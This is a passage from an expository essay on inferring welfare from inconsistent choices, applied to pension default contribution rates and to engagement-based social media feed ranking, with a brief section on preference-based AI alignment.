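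A trader therefore can't use the criterion to money-pump an adviser who follows it. The adviser also can't overrule a choice that counts as relevant, because the criterion never ranks the option chosen below another option in the same set. Bernheim and Rangel regard choices as a guide to welfare because they are choices, not because they reveal some deeper objective. They consider utility functions useful for predicting behaviour, but give them no direct role in judging what is good for someone. This almost reverses the 2011 argument, which claimed that helping people requires a utility function but predicting them doesn't.

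Because the criterion never overrules anyone, it may give very little guidance. Bernheim and Rangel note that with present bias, it may be informative about putting off a task but not about saving for retirement. The criterion allows for every timetable on which people might make and revise their decisions, so the bias can compound from one day to the next. Suppose the present-bias parameter β is 0.95 and each period lasts a day, and ignore ordinary impatience and everything else the person consumes. Under their formula, a sacrifice today then counts as a clear improvement only if the benefit is about 1.4 times as large when it comes in a week, 4.7 times in a month, and more than 100 million times in a year.

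The analyst can get more definite answers by leaving some choices out. Few people would object to ignoring the allergic woman's choice of walnut cake, since she thought it was plain sponge. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state such exclusions openly and base them on objective evidence where possible. But if the analyst also leaves out everything the employee does on impulse, the criterion depends on the same disputed judgement as purification.

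### The best default contribution

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov applied the criterion to the choice of a default, where it was more informative than the discouraging arithmetic suggests. In their model, employees choose only whether to accept the default or switch to their preferred contribution rate. Contributions and pensions both lie in the future, so present bias affects how much employees mind filling in the form to switch, but not which rate they want. When an employee's choices conflict, the analysis gives upper and lower limits on what a change of default is worth to her.

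The best default depends on why people stick with it:

| Why people keep the default | Best default |
|---|---|
| Present bias | Usually the highest rate that the employer matches |
| Not paying attention | Usually the highest rate that the employer matches |
| The default changes what they want, and all their choices count | Largely undetermined |
| The default changes what they want, and only choices made without a default count | Zero |

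The highest matched rate works well as a default because many people want to contribute exactly that much. If an employer matches contributions up to 6% of pay, an employee gets no match on anything she contributes above 6%. A default of 6% saves many people the trouble of filling in the form. With a generous match, a default of zero could cost employees 2% of their earnings or more. The upper and lower limits on these estimates were close together over the range that matters. In the version with present bias, this is partly because the people who fill in the form are mostly those who hardly mind doing it, so it makes little difference how the analyst counts their trouble.

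When the default changes what people want, economists call it an anchor. An employee who would have chosen 6% may settle on 4% after seeing a default of 3%. If all her choices count, she has no fixed preference to judge the default by. If only choices made without an anchor count, employees do about equally well under any default, but higher defaults cost employers and the government more. The best default for society is then zero, the opposite of the usual advice.

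Bernheim and colleagues think that anchoring is the most plausible of these explanations. It fits the contributions slightly better, and it lowers the estimated average cost of leaving the default from thousands of dollars to about $54. The case for a default of zero is not strong, because the data come from only three companies and nobody has observed how employees would choose without an anchor, so they had to assume that the anchor's effect would vanish.

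Further experiments could help decide between the explanations. If present bias is responsible, employees should change the default more often when an employer asks them to decide well in advance. Reminders should have a similar effect if employees aren't paying attention. Bernheim and colleagues knew of no direct evidence about deciding in advance, and the evidence on reminders was mixed. An employer has reason to run these experiments to choose a good default, but little reason to run them just to forecast contributions, because all the explanations predict that many employees will stay at the default.

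In the meantime, an employer could follow a rule that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2003 and choose the default that the fewest employees opt out of. Bernheim and colleagues found that this usually leaves employees only slightly worse off than the best policy would. But if employees anchor on the default, it influences how many of them opt out, so a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that the default makes them better off.

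### Standards that don't come from choices

An employer could instead look at how employees' lives go. Choi and colleagues report mixed evidence on this. In a large 2024 study by John Beshears and others, people whose employers enrolled them automatically took on extra unsecured debt worth about 20% of their additional pension savings, but they were also less likely to get into financial distress. An adviser who cares about well-being could count the lower risk of distress in favour of automatic enrolment without deciding which of an employee's choices was the real one.

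But to decide from such findings which choice to serve, the adviser has to weigh a tight month at 30 against a more comfortable one at 75, and people's survey answers at either age may not settle that. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly and inferring it from choices both raise serious conceptual difficulties. An adviser's idea of a good life may also override the client's.

Professional standards offer another way to judge the adviser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. The paper rejects the common assumptions that preferences adequately represent people's values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible,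 and that AI systems should therefore serve the preferences of one or more people.

The proposal also changes how we interpret the data used to train chatbots. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and treat the replies as preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which takes up the argument, describes these replies as judgements about whether an answer is good of its kind. Someone with no interest in pensions may still prefer the answer that mentions a pension's fees, because she knows that a good adviser would mention them. The paper also criticises training data for recording preferences at one moment, while people and the world keep changing. An employee who wants to contribute nothing at 25 may want to contribute 10% at 40.

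For a pension adviser, suitable standards could include explaining the employer's match, disclosing fees, checking that the client has understood, and asking again after a year or two. The adviser can do all of this even for a client who contributes 3% under one default and nothing under another. However, professional standards usually also require acting in the client's interest, and the adviser still has to determine what that is. Negotiation may not settle that question fairly either. Employers pay the matching contributions and fund managers earn fees on the savings, so both have reasons unrelated to the employee for wanting a particular default.

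### Serving someone with conflicting wants

One reply in the 2011 argument was that a helper has to model several conflicting wants at once. A single utility function can represent many such conflicts, including the employee's wish for both a better flat and a comfortable old age, and how much of one she would give up for the other. But it can't represent her if that trade-off changes with the default even though nothing she cares about has changed.

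Purification deals with this by treating at least one of the trade-offs as a mistake. It accommodates the reply only when there is independent evidence of a mistake, such as evidence that the employee didn't know her employer would match her contributions.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion comes closest to what the reply requires. If the employee maximises a different utility function under each default, and could face any set of options under either, their criterion ranks one option above another exactly when all of these functions do. Efe Ok's representation of incomplete preferences uses the same rule, and the helper can apply it without treating the employee as several people. The rule doesn't settle the question on which her utility functions disagree, but it rules out any option that is worse than another according to all of them.

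Sugden's standard leaves her to settle the conflict herself, so it doesn't require a model of what she wants. The standards of an adviser's role can also require the adviser to point out the conflict and help her think it through. A new employee with a blank form may need this help, because she may still be working out what to prefer.

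## Social media feeds: predicting clicks and serving users

A social media platform decides what to show a user many times a day and records what she does each time, whereas an employer sets a pension default once. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicting how each user will react to them. These predictions are good enough to keep people on the platform longer, but it is much less clear that they benefit.

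### How a feed ranks posts

Platforms use the word engagement for anything a user does with a post, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching. For each post it could show, the platform estimates the probability of each action, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. According to the trade publication PPC Land, X's published code predicts 15 actions, including replies, clicks and viewing time, as well as reports and blocks, which have negative weights.

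Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 20, two minutes of reading 10, and a report −100 (all the numbers here are invented):

| Post | Like | Reply | Read for two minutes | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the user's political party | 2% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.02 |
| Long article | 5% | 0.5% | 6% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

The user sees the insult first. If a reply counted no more than a like, the insult would score only 0.07 and come last, even though the forecasts would be the same.

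The score combines forecasts from behavioural predictors in the form of an expected utility, with the weights as the utilities. Whoever sets the weights decides what the platform treats as good. Platforms often want the weights that will bring the most people back over the long term. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that there is no agreed way to estimate those weights.

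Ranking by engagement increases use. In experiments in 2020, people whose feeds were mostly in chronological order spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. If time spent measured how much users benefit, these results would show that engagement ranking serves them better.

### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Someone at a party who has absent-mindedly eaten a whole bowl of crisps may not want the host to refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of a user with two selves. After each post, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

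The reflective self gets an average value of v from each post for as long as she is interested, and her interest survives each post with probability q. Every post also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she opens the app at all, then on average

posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts she reads while she is interested. The second covers the posts she reads after she has had enough, which only take up her time. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

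Set W to 1 and imagine three changes to the content:

| | v | q | p | Posts per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More that is worth reading | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three changes double the length of the session, but the first doubles the benefit and the other two halve it. A platform that sees only how long people stay can't tell which change it has made. Padded content can lengthen sessions even for people with no impulsive self, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions isn't the most beneficial, it must be more moreish, or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per post, or both.

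If the platform keeps making the original content more moreish, sessions grow to 15 posts, where the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point, the user's reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, chooses not to. The platform would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly deleted her account.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people, because what tempts them may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with moreishness, with v = 3 + 2p. The benefit then rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, at sessions of around 7 posts, and then falls. A platform that maximised session length would lengthen sessions to about 24 posts, where the benefit is again zero.

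In this model, the platform's only aim is to benefit its users. It goes wrong because it assumes that what users do shows what they want, so removing the profit motive wouldn't solve the problem. The model also assumes that users' real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection, much as economists do when they treat present bias as a mistake.

### What users said about their own feeds

Researchers can ask people about individual posts to find out whether they want the ones an engagement ranking selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.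 Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the chronological feed:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
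| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people wanted the tweets in the engagement feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, so engagement is some evidence of what they want. But they wanted the engagement feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's. The chronological feed also came from accounts they had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts can't explain the difference.

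Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each person's answers on roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for "No", and kept the ten tweets with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier than those in the engagement feed. They were also less politically hostile, mainly because fewer of them attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, and the stated-preference feed had fewer tweets from the other side. People's feelings about the two sides after reading didn't differ significantly between the feeds.

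Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility avoided most of this problem in the simulation. That version adds the researchers' own goal to what the users said they wanted. A real platform might also do better because it has far more posts to choose from, including civil ones by political opponents. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of the tweets in the simulation. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study doesn't show whether people would have been more satisfied with it after a month.

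In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring and tradition, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. People's own values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. One reason for the mismatch may be that people often reply to posts they dislike.

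The posts that people liked or shared matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 7% of the recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user replies to tell someone they are wrong, a ranking like the one in the invented example will show her more posts of the same kind. Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

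### How much use comes from self-control problems

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure how much more people use social media than they would with full self-control. In an experiment planned for about 2,000 smartphone users, they temporarily paid some people to use social media less and let some set limits on their own future screen time. The payments had lasting effects, which suggests that social media use is a habit. The limits reduced use substantially, which suggests a self-control problem, because people who can stop when they want to have little need for a limit.

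Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate.

The estimate depends on the model, and on the assumption that the limit someone sets in advance reflects what she wants better than her behaviour that evening does. But by this estimate, self-control problems explain less than a third of use, so a platform would also be wrong to treat scrolling in general as a mistake. Courts have begun to deal with similar questions. In a brief for Brookings (2026), the same economists cite *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a March 2026 decision that found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

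### Changing real feeds

Researchers can now alter people's feeds without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that reorder posts as they load. The largest such test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from a politically varied set of reliable sources.

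Taken together, the alternatives slightly reduced political hostility. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, enough to undo about two and a half years of its average growth in the United States. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. So at least on X, the existing ranking didn't maximise the time people spent there.

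Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those whose feeds had extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. The time people spent on X would suggest that they liked the changes, but users' reports across all three platforms were slightly negative. The effects might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, since people who post would then adapt to the new ranking. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones.

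Two other recent experiments tested changes to X alone. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved politically hostile posts down people's feeds for ten days, which narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 degrees. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched people between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. This had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and no effect on hostility between the parties. None of these experiments ranked posts by what users said they wanted, so the evidence for doing that still comes largely from simulations and platforms' reports of their own tests.

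### The case for watching what people do

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, partly because people may say what sounds good. A user may say in a survey that she wants science videos and then never finish one. Answers also depend on the wording of the question. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" The participants also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

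Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different survey questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Surveys also reach only a small fraction of users and posts, so a platform that ranks by stated preferences has to predict how everyone else would have answered. These predictions are usually rather poor. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers.

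Engagement may be a better guide when platforms measure it over longer periods. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the reverse, removing some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years.

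This fits the two-self model, in which the impulsive self prolongs a session but the reflective self decides whether to start one. The number of people who come back is therefore better evidence of benefit than the time they spend on each visit. But a user in the model returns whether her benefit is 20 or 5, so a loss of benefit affects retention only if it is large enough to make somebody leave. Habit weakens the evidence further, because a habitual user may open the app without the reflective self deciding to.

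### Telling wanting from clicking

Platforms can collect other evidence about which kind of content they are showing, for example by surveying people about how long they had meant to stay. If the user in the example wanted to read 5 posts but read 10, p is 5/6 under the model. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making it the only goal to minimise unwanted use, because unwanted use is also zero when someone never opens the app. When moreish content is also more enjoyable, the best feed may include a few posts that she would rather have skipped.

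A platform could also insert a break into the feed. People who are still interested will carry on after it, while those who stayed only on impulse will often leave. Similarly, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Both tests rely on an assumption about what the design change does. If people leave at the break because it annoys them, the platform will underestimate how much they wanted to stay.

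A platform could let users decide before they are tempted, by setting tonight's time limit in the morning or choosing today what kinds of posts they will see tomorrow. If they consistently choose less gossip for tomorrow than they watch today, impulse may explain the difference. But as with the employee who kept putting off her pension form, the choices alone don't show which of them the platform should serve. A platform that favours the morning's limit over the evening's scrolling has to assume that the user judges better in the morning.

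A platform could instead offer the settings and let the user decide, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use such controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. The default also affects which setting people end up with. An internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, found that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when it was already on.
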